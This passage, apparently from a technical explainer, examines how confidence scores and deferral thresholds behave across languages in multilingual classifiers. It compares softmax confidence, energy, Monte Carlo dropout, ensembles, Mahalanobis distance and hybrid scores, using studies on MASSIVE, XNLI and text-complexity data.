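| Threshold of 0.9 | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean paired gap over 50 languages, points (95% interval) | 11.2 (9.0–13.3) | 11.7 (10.2–13.2) | 8.6 (7.2–9.9) |
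| Handled share in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Handled share in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Handled share in Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Selective error in English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest selective error in any language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| ECE in English, points | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Range of ECE over all languages, points | 2.2–5.7 | 2.4–8.8 | 3.5–9.4 |

The gap favours English in all 50 languages for all three models. In a smaller test of gpt-6-luna with 150 other MASSIVE items, English's average lead in handled share grew from 6 points at a threshold of 0.7 to 15 at 0.95. The lead tended to be larger over languages with less data and fewer language tools, although the pattern was uneven. It averaged 17 points in the second-lowest of six resource classes, 22 in the next class up and 8 in the highest.

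ECE does not reveal the drop in gpt-6-luna's handled share. In every language, the model's ECE is within 1.8 points of the English figure, while its handled share is up to 32 points lower than in English. The comparison could have missed small differences in ECE, since a typical language would have had to differ from English by about 3.6 points to be detected. Microsoft-Decision-1 has a detectably higher ECE than in English in one language, but a detectably lower handled share in 44. For Perplexity Decider, the counts are six and 47.

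gpt-6-luna is right on 78% of English requests and 66% of Swahili ones. It defers 32% of all Swahili requests despite answering them correctly, compared with 22% of all English requests. The Swahili result resembles the invented Language C in the first section, where accurate scores rarely cleared the threshold.

### The opposite failure on XNLI

The same model behaves differently on XNLI sentence pairs. Yao and colleagues gave gpt-6-luna 300 pairs in each of 15 languages. At a threshold of 0.9, it handled 68% of the English pairs and got 11% of those wrong. In Swahili it handled 56% and got 28% of those wrong, and in Urdu its error rate on the pairs it handled was 29%. ECE did show this problem. It was 9 points in English and 21 in Swahili, and detectably higher than in English in 10 of the other 14 languages.

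In November 2026, Šuppa and Kopčan reported a similar contrast in a wider range of decision models. For each model and task, they chose a threshold that would allow 5% error in English, then used it in 11 other languages. On XNLI, the six models they could assess had selective errors of 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French. On MASSIVE, selective error stayed near 5% for most models, but they handled fewer requests. Jev handled 46.8% of requests in English and 10.8% in Swahili.

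The number of labels may contribute to this difference. If a model cannot interpret a word in a voice request, several of the 59 intents may remain plausible, and the model will spread its probability among them. In a sentence pair, misreading one word can make a contradiction look like agreement without making the pair look ambiguous. Neither study tests this explanation, and the two datasets also differ in how people translated them.

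### What could explain the gap on MASSIVE?

**Lower accuracy.** Yao and colleagues recalculated the handled share in each language as if 75% of the answers were correct. They kept the rate at which each model handled its right answers and the rate at which it handled its wrong ones:

adjusted handled share = 0.75 × share of right answers handled + 0.25 × share of wrong answers handled

In English, gpt-6-luna handles about 72% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones, for an adjusted handled share of 57%. In Swahili, it handles about 51% and 6%, for an adjusted share of 40%. Averaged over all languages, English still leads by 6.9 to 9.0 points, depending on the model. More wrong answers therefore do not fully explain why the models handle fewer requests outside English.

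However, the adjustment does not remove every effect of lower accuracy. A calibrated model that is less accurate in a language must give lower scores to some of its right answers in that language, because its scores cannot fully separate right answers from wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.95, the invented classifier would handle 71% of answers in Language F and none in Language G. After the same adjustment, the figures would be 65% and zero, so most of the gap would remain even though it comes entirely from the difference in accuracy.

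**Translated test data.** MASSIVE's requests were originally in English, so awkward translations might lower the models' confidence on requests in other languages. To check this, the researchers used InjongoIntent, a dataset of requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages. Human translators had translated 622 of them into English. When a model answered both versions correctly, it still handled the English one more often, by 28.5 points for gpt-6-luna, 33.4 for Microsoft-Decision-1 and 25.0 for Perplexity Decider.

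These gaps are much larger than the MASSIVE averages but close to the MASSIVE gaps for Swahili, which are 25, 30 and 22 points, so the difference from the averages may come mostly from the choice of languages. Awkward translation into African languages cannot explain the result, because the texts were originally written in those languages. The translators may have made the English versions plainer, though, which could raise confidence on them.

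The developer's question and intent descriptions were in English, which might put requests in other languages at a disadvantage. Yao and colleagues used language models to translate these, then repeated the test with 150 items per language. For gpt-6-luna, the mean paired gap grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points. It fell slightly for the other two models, from 10.7 to 8.4 and from 8.1 to 7.4, but these changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

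The short identifiers attached to the options, such as "alarm_set", remained in English in that test. Šuppa and Kopčan replaced those with neutral ones as well. This fully translated version lowered Brier skill by an average of 0.055 for six models on MASSIVE. Brier skill measures improvement over giving every option the same probability, and a perfect score is 1. No native speaker checked the translations in this experiment, so poor wording may account for some of the loss. Still, neither study suggests that translating the developer's text would close the gap.

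**Too little labelled data.** Yao and colleagues also sent the 1,000 MASSIVE requests to an XLM-R classifier fine-tuned on labelled requests in all 51 languages. Its mean paired gap was only 1.8 points (0.9 to 2.7), but it made more errors. The share of its handled answers that were wrong was highest in Khmer, at 13.9%, and its ECE ranged from 9.4 to 14.0 points across languages.

Labelled data may have helped the classifier interpret the other languages, but overconfidence could also have produced the small gap between languages. In English, 96% of the classifier's correct answers cleared the confidence threshold, compared with 72% to 85% for the decision models. When nearly every correct answer clears the threshold, there is little room for languages to differ. The classifier also differs from the decision models in architecture and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect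 of labelled data.

The small open model laya-multilingual is a more extreme case. On XNLI, it handled between 71% and 83% of pairs in every language, but its selective error ranged from 9% in English to 34% in the worst language. Similar handled shares, like similar ECE, therefore don't prove that a model is equally reliable across languages.

### When is lower confidence a defect?

Measuring the paired gap requires knowing which answers are right, and that information isn't available to the application when gpt-6-luna answers the Swahili request with a confidence of 0.52. If about 52% of all Swahili answers with that score are right, the score is accurate, and acting on all of them would produce errors almost half the time. If 95% are right, the score is much too low, and recalibration could help. A developer has to check many answers with similar scores to tell which is the case.

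On MASSIVE, gpt-6-luna looks closer to the first case. Its ECE is low, and its answers with confidence above 0.9 are no more accurate in the languages with low handled shares. Its selective error is 5.8% in Swahili and 8.1% in Javanese, compared with 5.1% in English. LLaMA3's underconfidence in Japanese, described earlier, is an example of the second case.

Yao and colleagues found further evidence by comparing the languages at a common error rate. For each language, they used half of the items to find the lowest threshold that kept selective error within 5%, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The table compares the results with the shares handled at a threshold of 0.9. The average for the other languages at 0.9 comes from the study's rounded figures for each language.

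| Handled share | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, threshold of 0.9 | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| English, 5% error target | 58% | 81% | 87% |
| Average of other languages, threshold of 0.9 | 48% | 61% | 67% |
| Average of other languages, 5% error target | 41% | 63% | 68% |
| English lead at the 5% target, points | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |

Fitting a threshold to each language widened the English lead, which should have narrowed if the models were simply too cautious outside English. With Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider, the 5% target allowed a lower threshold and a higher handled share in English but barely changed the average for the other languages. With gpt-6-luna, the other languages' average handled share fell. On average, then, the low handled shares outside English reflect a real difficulty in picking out enough reliable answers,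 although individual languages may still have scores that are too low.

Confidence scores can be accurate even when the service is poor. The question about the time is equally clear to Swahili and English speakers in their own languages, so a model that handled both languages equally well could give both versions a high score. Until a model does, Swahili speakers get fewer automatic answers and may wait longer for a person. Raising the Swahili scores would not solve this, because it would also let through more wrong answers. It would be better to improve the model or the text it receives. When Yao and colleagues translated the requests into English first, the mean paired gap at 0.9 fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

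## How do the alternative confidence scores work?

When a developer cannot improve a model in a lower-resource language, another score may still identify its errors better than softmax confidence does. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) tested many of the alternatives on an mBERT classifier that labels sentences in several languages as simple or complex. The table also includes the energy score and deep ensembles, which the paper did not test.

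| Source of the score | Scores | What the developer needs | Extra computing per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | Entropy | The label probabilities | Almost none |
| One pass | Energy | The logits | Almost none |
| Several passes of one model | Averaged maximum probability, entropy of the average, probability variance, BALD | A model whose dropout can stay on | One pass per repetition |
| Several models | The same four scores | Several trained classifiers | One pass per model |
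| The text's vector | Mahalanobis distance, local outlier factor, isolation forest | The vectors of the training texts, or statistics computed from them | A calculation or search after the pass |
| Hybrids | Combined ranks | A distance, a probability and other texts to rank against | Little beyond the two parts |

Most of these are uncertainty scores, so a higher value means more doubt.

### Unfamiliar text and wrong answers

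Several of the scores come from research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of telling whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Error detection is the separate task of telling whether the classifier's label is wrong.

The two tasks are the same when none of the classifier's labels is correct. A classifier of animals and vehicles is bound to be wrong about a photograph of a house number. Similarly, Ulmer and colleagues used an English test set of 1,000 voice commands that matched none of their classifier's intents. The tasks differ for a Swahili review, because it is still positive, neutral or negative and a sentiment classifier may well label it correctly.

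Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 English reviews and 700 of 1,000 Swahili reviews correctly, and a score gives 0 to every English review and 1 to every Swahili one. The score detects unfamiliar input perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 1, but within either language it detects errors no better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.5. Pooling the two languages raises the ROC-AUC for errors to 0.66, because three quarters of the errors are in Swahili. Pooled results can therefore make a score appear to detect errors when it only detects the language.

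*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that common scores measure whether a text has an unusual vector or a low-confidence prediction, rather than measuring unfamiliarity directly. A text from a new source may have neither. Ulmer and colleagues used ROC-AUC to test whether a score distinguished familiar from unfamiliar text, and separately used its rank correlation with the model's loss to test whether it tracked mistakes.

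### Entropy

Softmax confidence uses only the largest probability. Entropy uses all of them:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

With two labels, the second probability is always 1 minus the first, so entropy depends only on the top probability. As the top probability rises from 0.5 to 1, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, so a text with higher softmax confidence always has lower entropy. A classifier therefore defers the same texts with either score at any given handled share, and the two scores have the same ROC-AUC and AURC. In Khallaf and Sharoff's two-label task, the two scores have identical ROC-AUC figures in all five languages of the main test.

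Calibration figures can still differ because entropy is on a different scale from confidence. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to an entropy of 0.47 bits, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.53, which is not an estimate of the chance that the prediction is right.

With three or more labels, softmax confidence and entropy can rank answers differently. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 have an entropy of 1.37 bits, while 0.55, 0.45 and 0 have 0.99 bits. The first answer ranks higher by softmax confidence and the second by entropy. If every probability were perfectly calibrated, softmax confidence would rank answers better, since the top probability would be the chance that the answer is right. Entropy can improve the ranking only when the probabilities are wrong in a way that can be detected from those of the lower-ranked labels. That could happen in a lower-resource language, but entropy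 is also low when the encoder places a text far on the wrong side of a decision boundary, as in the invented Language D.

### The energy score

Energy uses the logits before the softmax function removes their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its simplest form, as:

energy = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Lower energy means that the input looks more familiar. The Swahili review in the first section had logits of 4, 1 and 0, so its energy is −ln 58.3, or −4.07. Logits of 104, 101 and 100 would give the same softmax confidence of 0.94 but an energy of −104.07. The two scores are linked exactly:

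ln(softmax confidence) = largest logit + energy

For the review, this gives 4 − 4.07 = −0.07, the logarithm of 0.94.

Liu and colleagues compare softmax confidence with energy on two photographs. The classifier gave the familiar one a confidence of 1.0 and the unfamiliar one 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Energy can be computed without retraining the classifier or tuning any settings.

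*Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) derives the same link for a classifier of user requests and treats it as proof that energy is the better score. The equation proves only that the scores differ by the largest logit. Experiments have to establish whether that logit is related to familiarity or errors. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that unfamiliar images tend to have a lower top logit and higher logits for the other labels. The lower top logit raises energy, as it should for unfamiliar inputs, but the higher logits for the other labels lower it.

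With two labels, there is less reason to expect energy to improve on softmax confidence. Energy then equals a term that depends only on softmax confidence, minus the average of the two logits. Only that average can make energy rank texts differently from softmax confidence, and cross-entropy training does not control it, because adding the same number to both logits leaves the loss unchanged. Ulmer and colleagues tested a related score, n / (n + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)), which increases with energy and so ranks texts identically.

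Energy may help in a lower-resource language if the encoder gives texts in that language lower logits overall. But it can't reflect any information in the vector that the logits leave out. An application that receives only probabilities also can't compute it, because softmax removes the overall level of the logits.

### Several passes with dropout

Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units for each example. Developers normally turn it off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on and running each input several times, a method known as Monte Carlo dropout. The trained weights stay the same, but each pass uses a different part of the network. The passes can run in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

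If pass t gives label c a probability of pₜ(c), and p̄(c) is the average over T passes, the usual scores are:

averaged maximum probability = largest p̄(c)

entropy of the average = −Σ p̄(c) log₂ p̄(c), summed over labels

probability variance = average over labels and passes of (pₜ(c) − p̄(c))²

BALD = entropy of the average − average entropy of the passes

BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It is the measure of model uncertainty introduced earlier, applied to dropout passes.

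This invented example shows what each score measures. The classifier processes each of two reviews three times, and the table lists the probabilities of positive, neutral and negative, in that order.

| | Review 1 | Review 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.62, 0.05, 0.33 |
| Second pass | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.62, 0.05, 0.33 |
| Third pass | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.62, 0.05, 0.33 |
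| Average | 0.62, 0.05, 0.33 | 0.62, 0.05, 0.33 |
| Averaged maximum probability | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Entropy of the average | 1.17 bits | 1.17 bits |
| Probability variance | 0.107 | 0 |
| BALD | 0.61 bits | 0 bits |

Every pass on Review 1 is 90% confident, but one of them predicts the opposite label. A single pass would meet a threshold of 0.9, but the average of 0.62 does not. On Review 2, the passes all have similarly low confidence because the text is ambiguous. The first two scores don't distinguish between the reviews, but the last two do because they measure only disagreement between passes.

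Probability variance and BALD would therefore rate Review 2 as completely safe, although its label has roughly a 38% chance of being wrong if the probabilities are accurate. BALD's original purpose was to choose which examples a person should label next, and Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) used it this way for images in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*. A low score for an ambiguous image is appropriate for that task because its label would teach the model little, but ignoring ambiguity can be a serious omission when the goal is to find errors.

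The maximum of the averaged probabilities cannot exceed the mean of the passes' top probabilities, and it is lower when the passes disagree on the top label. This helps when a classifier is overconfident, but when it is already underconfident, averaging may send even more correct answers to a person. With two labels, the entropy of the averaged probabilities again ranks predictions the same way as their maximum.

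The number of passes also affects how much the score varies between runs. If a label's probability varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 20 passes still has a standard error of about 0.045, so the same text could score above a threshold of 0.9 in one run and below it in another.

### What disagreement might reveal in another language

Dropout may expose features that the encoder has learned only weakly. Suppose an English review and a Swahili review both have a logit gap of 3, which gives a softmax confidence of 0.95. The English gap is the sum of 100 small contributions from different units, while the Swahili gap comes from two units. Dropout switches each unit off 10% of the time and scales up the rest to compensate.

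In English, losing a few units hardly changes confidence, which has a standard deviation of about 0.005. In Swahili, losing one of the two units cuts confidence to 0.84, and the standard deviation is about 0.065, some 14 times as large. In this example, the weakness in Swahili is clear from the probability variance but barely visible in the averaged maximum probability, which is 0.95 for English and 0.94 for Swahili.

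Real encoders may not store languages this way. All the passes also share the same pretraining, so if the encoder strongly associates a Swahili word with the wrong meaning, every pass may give the same wrong answer. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) warn in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* that scores from repeated sampling can stay overconfident when the underlying model is badly calibrated. They also find that, in practice, methods only partly separate model uncertainty from data uncertainty.

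### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble replaces the dropout passes with separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the training examples in a different order, and the ensemble averages their probabilities:

p̄(c) = (p₁(c) + p₂(c) + … + p₅(c)) / 5

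All four dropout scores also work on these probabilities. "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" trains every network on the full dataset, because giving each one a different random sample made results worse. The paper also suggests that Monte Carlo dropout is easier to understand as an ensemble when the dropout rate hasn't been tuned to the data, because a true Bayesian estimate would have to depend on the data.

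Five networks need five times as much training, memory and computing as one. In *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) consider this hardly practical for real applications.

An ensemble is appealing for a zero-shot classifier because English training examples don't fully determine how the networks treat Swahili, so five networks might agree on English reviews and disagree on Swahili ones. But if all five start from the same copy of XLM-R, only the small classification layer begins with random weights. They have the same tokeniser and the same gaps in pretraining, so they are likely to share more mistakes than five networks trained from scratch. Combining XLM-R with mBERT would give more variety, but mBERT is a weaker model.

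### Mahalanobis distance

The remaining single scores compare a text's vector with those of the training texts. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed using Mahalanobis distance for this. Such scores can use information that softmax confidence lacks. In image tests, *ViM* (2022) found that part of the vector does not affect the logits but still helps to identify unfamiliar input.

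To set up the score, a developer runs the training texts through the classifier, averages the vectors for each label, and computes how the features vary and move together around those averages. For a new text with vector h, the score is the distance to the nearest label's average:

Mahalanobis score = smallest value over labels of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average vector for label c, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all labels. The inverse of Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training texts vary little. If the features are independent, the formula divides each squared deviation by that feature's variance and adds up the results.

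The toy classifier gave a text with features 1 and 50 a confidence of 0.95. If positive English reviews have average features of 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each, the text's distance from them is 50²/0.5², or 10,000. The average distance for positive English reviews is 2, which equals the number of features.

A shared covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) notes that estimating it requires more training examples than features, and that sharing one matrix among the labels makes this easier because all the examples contribute. A classifier fine-tuned on 100 sentences has far fewer examples than features, so its matrix has no inverse. The developer would have to reduce the number of features or adjust the matrix before inverting it.

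The Mahalanobis score does not measure how ambiguous a review is. In the invented English data, positive and negative reviews centred on 1.5 and −1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A review at 0 is equally likely to be either, while one at 3 is almost certainly positive. Both lie 1.5 from the nearest centre, so they get the same score of 2.25.

### Why a distance may flag a whole language

Suppose that a text's Swahili version has the same vector as its English version plus a fixed shift of half a standard deviation in each of the 768 features. Suppose also that the features are independent and normally distributed. English texts have an average distance of 768 from the centre of their own label, with a standard deviation of 39. The shift adds 768 × 0.5² = 192, so Swahili texts average 960, with a standard deviation of 48.

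The small differences in each feature add up, so the score separates English from Swahili almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. A threshold that accepts 95% of English texts would reject more than 99% of Swahili ones. But the extra 192 is the same for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help rank errors within Swahili. Any remaining ranking depends on all 768 features, most of which may have little to do with the label.

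If the training texts include Swahili, the averages and covariance reflect it, so the problem should shrink. A developer with only unlabelled Swahili text could subtract its average vector, which would remove a fixed shift but not other differences. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes Mahalanobis++, a variant that first scales every vector to the same length. This would probably change little in encoders such as XLM-R, because their layer normalisation already removes most differences in length.

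Better classification doesn't guarantee a better distance score either. In image tests, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) added a training term that pulled each label's vectors closer together. Accuracy improved, but the average ROC-AUC for detecting unfamiliar images fell from 0.948 to 0.937.

### Outlier detectors

Mahalanobis distance assumes that each label's vectors form a single cloud of the same shape. The local outlier factor instead compares a text with its nearest neighbours among the training texts:

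local outlier factor = average density around the neighbours / density around the text

Density is roughly 1 divided by the average distance to nearby training texts. If a text is on average 4 units from its neighbours and they are 1 unit from theirs, the densities are 0.25 and 1, and the factor is 1 / 0.25 = 4. A factor near 1 means the text is no more isolated than its neighbours. The developer has to keep the training vectors and search them for every new text.

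An isolation forest uses random decision trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature and a cutoff at random and splits the training vectors until most stand alone. An unusual vector tends to separate after fewer splits. The usual formula is:

isolation score = 2^(−average number of splits / expected number of splits)

For trees built on 256 vectors, the expected number of splits is about 10.2. A text that takes 10.2 splits on average scores 0.5, while one that takes 5 scores 0.71. Once the developer has built the trees, the method no longer needs the training vectors.

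Both detectors can flag a new language for the same reason as Mahalanobis distance. The local outlier factor is especially likely to do so if all the Swahili vectors form a tight group away from the English ones. Their closeness to each other doesn't count, because the method looks for neighbours only among the training texts. Khallaf and Sharoff point out that such scores are limited in practice because they need training data, which the user of a ready-made classifier may not have.

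### Hybrid scores

Vazhentsev and colleagues' method, hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ), accounts for two sources of error. It uses a distance to measure how unfamiliar a text is and softmax uncertainty, which is 1 minus softmax confidence, to measure how ambiguous it is. A distance of 960 can't be compared directly with an uncertainty of 0.1, so HUQ replaces each value with the text's rank in a set of texts, where a higher rank means more doubt.

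| Type of text | How HUQ scores it |
|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | Rank of its softmax uncertainty among familiar texts only |
| Familiar but ambiguous | Rank of its softmax uncertainty among all texts |
| Unfamiliar | (1 − α) × rank of its distance + α × rank of its softmax uncertainty |

Two cutoffs determine which row applies, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the developer tunes for the task. Suppose an unfamiliar text ranks 950th of 1,000 by distance but only 200th by softmax uncertainty. With α at 0.4, its score is 0.6 × 950 + 0.4 × 200 = 650. Softmax confidence alone would have placed it in the most trusted fifth of texts. HUQ still gives the softmax probability some weight because models can often make sensible predictions on unfamiliar text. Khallaf and Sharoff's formula uses the weighted sum for every text.

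With several languages, the scores depend heavily on which texts are ranked together. Suppose a mixed set has 500 English and 500 Swahili texts, and every Swahili text has a larger distance than every English text. The average distance rank is then about 750 for Swahili and 250 for English. With α at 0.5, this adds 250 places to the average Swahili score relative to English, whether or not the answers are right. Ranking each language separately removes this penalty, but the distance ranks may then be mostly noise, which would dilute any useful order in the probabilities. Ranks also hide a general decline in accuracy, since half of the texts always rank in the lower half, however many answers are wrong.

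*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) proposes a hybrid that uses distance in nearly the opposite way. It combines softmax confidence with a probe, a small model trained on labelled examples to recognise errors from internal activations. The distance only sets their weights. If R is the text's distance rank among the training texts, scaled from 0 to 1, then:

weight of softmax score = R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and 1 otherwise

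weight of probe = 1 − weight of softmax score

A text with R of 0.2 gets weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while any text in the more distant half relies on softmax confidence alone. If the distance measure placed every sentence in a new language in that half, the probe would never be used. That could be a sensible precaution, since Datta and colleagues' English-trained error detectors did barely better than chance in Urdu, but the application would still have only the softmax confidence it started with.

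## Which scores hold up better across languages?

For fine-tuned text classifiers, the best evidence favours Monte Carlo dropout. In one study, it beat softmax confidence on all five test sets taken from a new source. The advantage also appears in English, so much of it seems to come from the change of source. In some large language models, probabilities from earlier layers rank errors better than those from the final layer. Reasoning in English also seems to narrow the gap between languages for large language models.

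### Sorting simple sentences from complex ones

Khallaf and Sharoff fine-tuned mBERT to separate simple sentences from complex ones in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. The labels come from Readme++, which grades texts on the European scale for language learners. Grades up to B1 count as simple, and the top two, C1 and C2, count as complex. The dataset is small, with 1,744 sentences in English and 965 in Hindi. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, so the classifier saw labelled examples in all five languages.

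They then tested the same classifiers on other datasets. One pairs articles from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, with the matching Wikipedia entries. It covers two languages from the fine-tuning data, English and French, and two that were absent from it, Catalan and Spanish. Another, Simplext, has 334 Spanish news sentences, half of them simplified by hand.

The study's practical test is to defer the most uncertain sentences and see how much the results on the rest improve. It measures results by macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of the classifier's uses of the label that are right, and recall is the share of texts with that label that it finds. The two combine as:

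F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. It averaged 0.83 on Readme++, 0.68 on the encyclopedia text and 0.67 on Simplext. Deferring sentences at random would leave macro-F1 roughly unchanged.

On Readme++, deferring the 10% of sentences with the lowest softmax confidence raised macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.85, according to the paper's summary figure. The table shows the gains by language. "Dropout" here means the average maximum probability over 20 passes.

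| Gain in macro-F1 after deferring 10%, points | Softmax confidence | Dropout | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.37 | 2.74 | 2.85 |
| English | 3.18 | 2.87 | 2.99 |
| French | 3.00 | 3.03 | 3.42 |
| Russian | 3.82 | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| Hindi | 1.91 | 2.57 | 2.07 |
| Average | 3.06 | 3.08 | 3.10 |

The three scores perform almost equally well on familiar kinds of text. Softmax confidence does best in Arabic and English and worst in Hindi.

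Some scores perform better than others when the source changes. The next table shows the gains after deferring 15%, with the standard deviation over the five trained classifiers in brackets.

| Gain in macro-F1 after deferring 15%, points | Language in fine-tuning data? | Softmax confidence | Dropout | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, encyclopedias | Yes | 2.56 (0.97) | 4.64 (0.94) | 1.05 (1.05) |
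| French, encyclopedias | Yes | 2.15 (0.26) | 2.85 (0.29) | 1.33 (0.31) |
| Catalan, encyclopedias | No | −0.13 (1.98) | 2.61 (0.75) | 1.04 (1.24) |
| Spanish, encyclopedias | No | 2.64 (0.65) | 2.98 (0.56) | 2.45 (0.30) |
| Spanish, simplified news | No | −0.16 (6.21) | 2.78 (6.04) | −3.13 (8.01) |

Dropout beats softmax confidence in every row, and also beats Mahalanobis distance. Khallaf and Sharoff conclude that dropout scores do consistently better when the domain or language changes, "particularly in lower-resource languages where softmax confidence begins to break down". For familiar text in higher-resource languages, they recommend softmax confidence and entropy as the safer choice. Both come from the prediction itself, with almost no extra computation.

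Dropout was the slowest option in the study. On one NVIDIA L40S graphics card, softmax confidence took about 1.6 seconds per fold, Mahalanobis distance 5.8 and dropout 21.1. Dropout took 13 times as long as softmax confidence, although it may still be fast enough. If a fold is a fifth of the 6,215 sentences in Readme++, dropout took about 17 milliseconds per sentence.

### Is it the language or the domain?

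The conclusion that dropout handles unfamiliar text better fits the figures well, but the part about lower-resource languages has much weaker support.

English is the clearest problem for the idea that softmax confidence degrades because a language has little data. It has more pretraining text than any other language and more labelled sentences than the other four in this study, yet dropout beats softmax confidence by 2.1 points on English encyclopedia text. On the encyclopedia sets for Catalan and Spanish, both new to the classifier, dropout leads by 2.7 points and only 0.3 points. Its average lead is 1.5 points in these two languages and 1.4 in the two familiar ones. If a language being new did much harm to softmax confidence by itself, the lead should be clearly larger in the new languages. These results don't show even a moderate effect, but two languages in each group are too few to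 rule one out.

The labels' meaning also changes with the source. Readme++ grades the difficulty of the text, whereas the encyclopedia sets count a sentence as complex because it comes from Wikipedia. If a classifier confidently labels a plainly written Wikipedia sentence as simple, that sensible answer can therefore count as an error. This affects every language in the set, and it is another reason not to treat the Catalan result as evidence that the classifier handles Catalan poorly.

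Hindi and Catalan are not very low-resource either. mBERT's pretraining included both. Catalan has one of the larger Wikipedias and is closely related to French, which was in the fine-tuning data. Hindi had nearly as many labelled sentences as Russian. The study includes no language as low-resource as Swahili, let alone Hausa or Somali, so its results provide little direct evidence about the languages where other studies found the worst calibration.

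### How large are the differences?

The apparent breakdown of softmax confidence in Hindi rests on very few sentences. Each of the five folds has about 193 Hindi sentences, so deferring 10% means deferring about 19. Of the sentences deferred using dropout, 42.7% were misclassified, compared with 37.8% for softmax confidence, or roughly eight errors out of 19 against seven. Macro-F1 rose by 2.57 points with dropout and 1.91 with softmax confidence, but each gain has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across folds, nearly twice the 0.66-point difference between them. Dropout may have a real advantage of this size, but five small folds can't establish it.

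The paper describes these percentages as the share of errors that a score captures, which can't be right. It reports that the best methods capture 58% of errors by rejecting 1% of sentences, but about 18% of all predictions are wrong, so even a perfect score could catch only about one error in 18 by rejecting that many. The percentages make sense as the share of rejected sentences that were misclassified, and under that reading they closely match the reported gains in macro-F1 in English, French and Hindi.

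Catalan has 2,633 sentences, and dropout's advantage there is more than noise. In the study's own significance test, softmax confidence ranks below dropout when 15% of sentences are deferred. But its gain of −0.13 points understates how useful softmax confidence was. Based on the recall for each label, the classifier got about 36% of the Catalan sentences wrong. Of the sentences that softmax confidence deferred, 44% were wrong, so it did better than chance. Deferring them would raise accuracy from about 63.5% to 64.9%, and using dropout instead would raise it to 66.6%.

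The classifier found only 49% of the complex Catalan sentences. If it defers many of those, F1 for that label falls, so macro-F1 can fall even while accuracy rises. A developer who cares about both labels equally has good reason to prefer dropout. For one who only wants fewer wrong answers, dropout's lead is 1.7 points rather than 2.7.

On Simplext, 15% is only 50 sentences and the standard deviations are above 6 points, so the result isn't evidence either way.

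### A ranking that depends on the measure

Khallaf and Sharoff conclude in favour of dropout, but earlier in the paper they call softmax confidence strong on nearly all measures and Mahalanobis distance the most reliable and consistent choice overall. They base those earlier assessments on Readme++, where the text is familiar, and their preference for dropout on results from the new sources.

On Readme++, softmax confidence ranks errors at least as well as dropout, with a ROC-AUC of 0.64 against 0.63 in Arabic, 0.70 against 0.65 in English, 0.64 against 0.62 in French and 0.65 against 0.64 in Russian. Isolation forest, a detector built from random trees, beats both, with 0.73 to 0.78 in those four languages. But when isolation forest sets aside 15% of the encyclopedia sentences, macro-F1 falls by 0.5 points in English and 0.2 in Catalan. A developer who chose a score by its ROC-AUC on familiar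 text would therefore have picked one of the worst for the new source.

Softmax confidence is about as well calibrated in Hindi as in the other four languages, with an ECE of 15 or 16 points in all five. Mean confidence is within one point of accuracy in Hindi, but eight points below it in English. Dropout's averaged probability is no better calibrated, with an ECE of 16 to 17 points in Arabic, English, French and Hindi. These figures are hard to compare with those from other studies, because Khallaf and Sharoff rescale uncertainty before subtracting it from 1. With two labels, softmax uncertainty cannot exceed 0.5. If the rescaling stretches that range to run from 0 to 1, a softmax confidence of 0.75 becomes 0.5.

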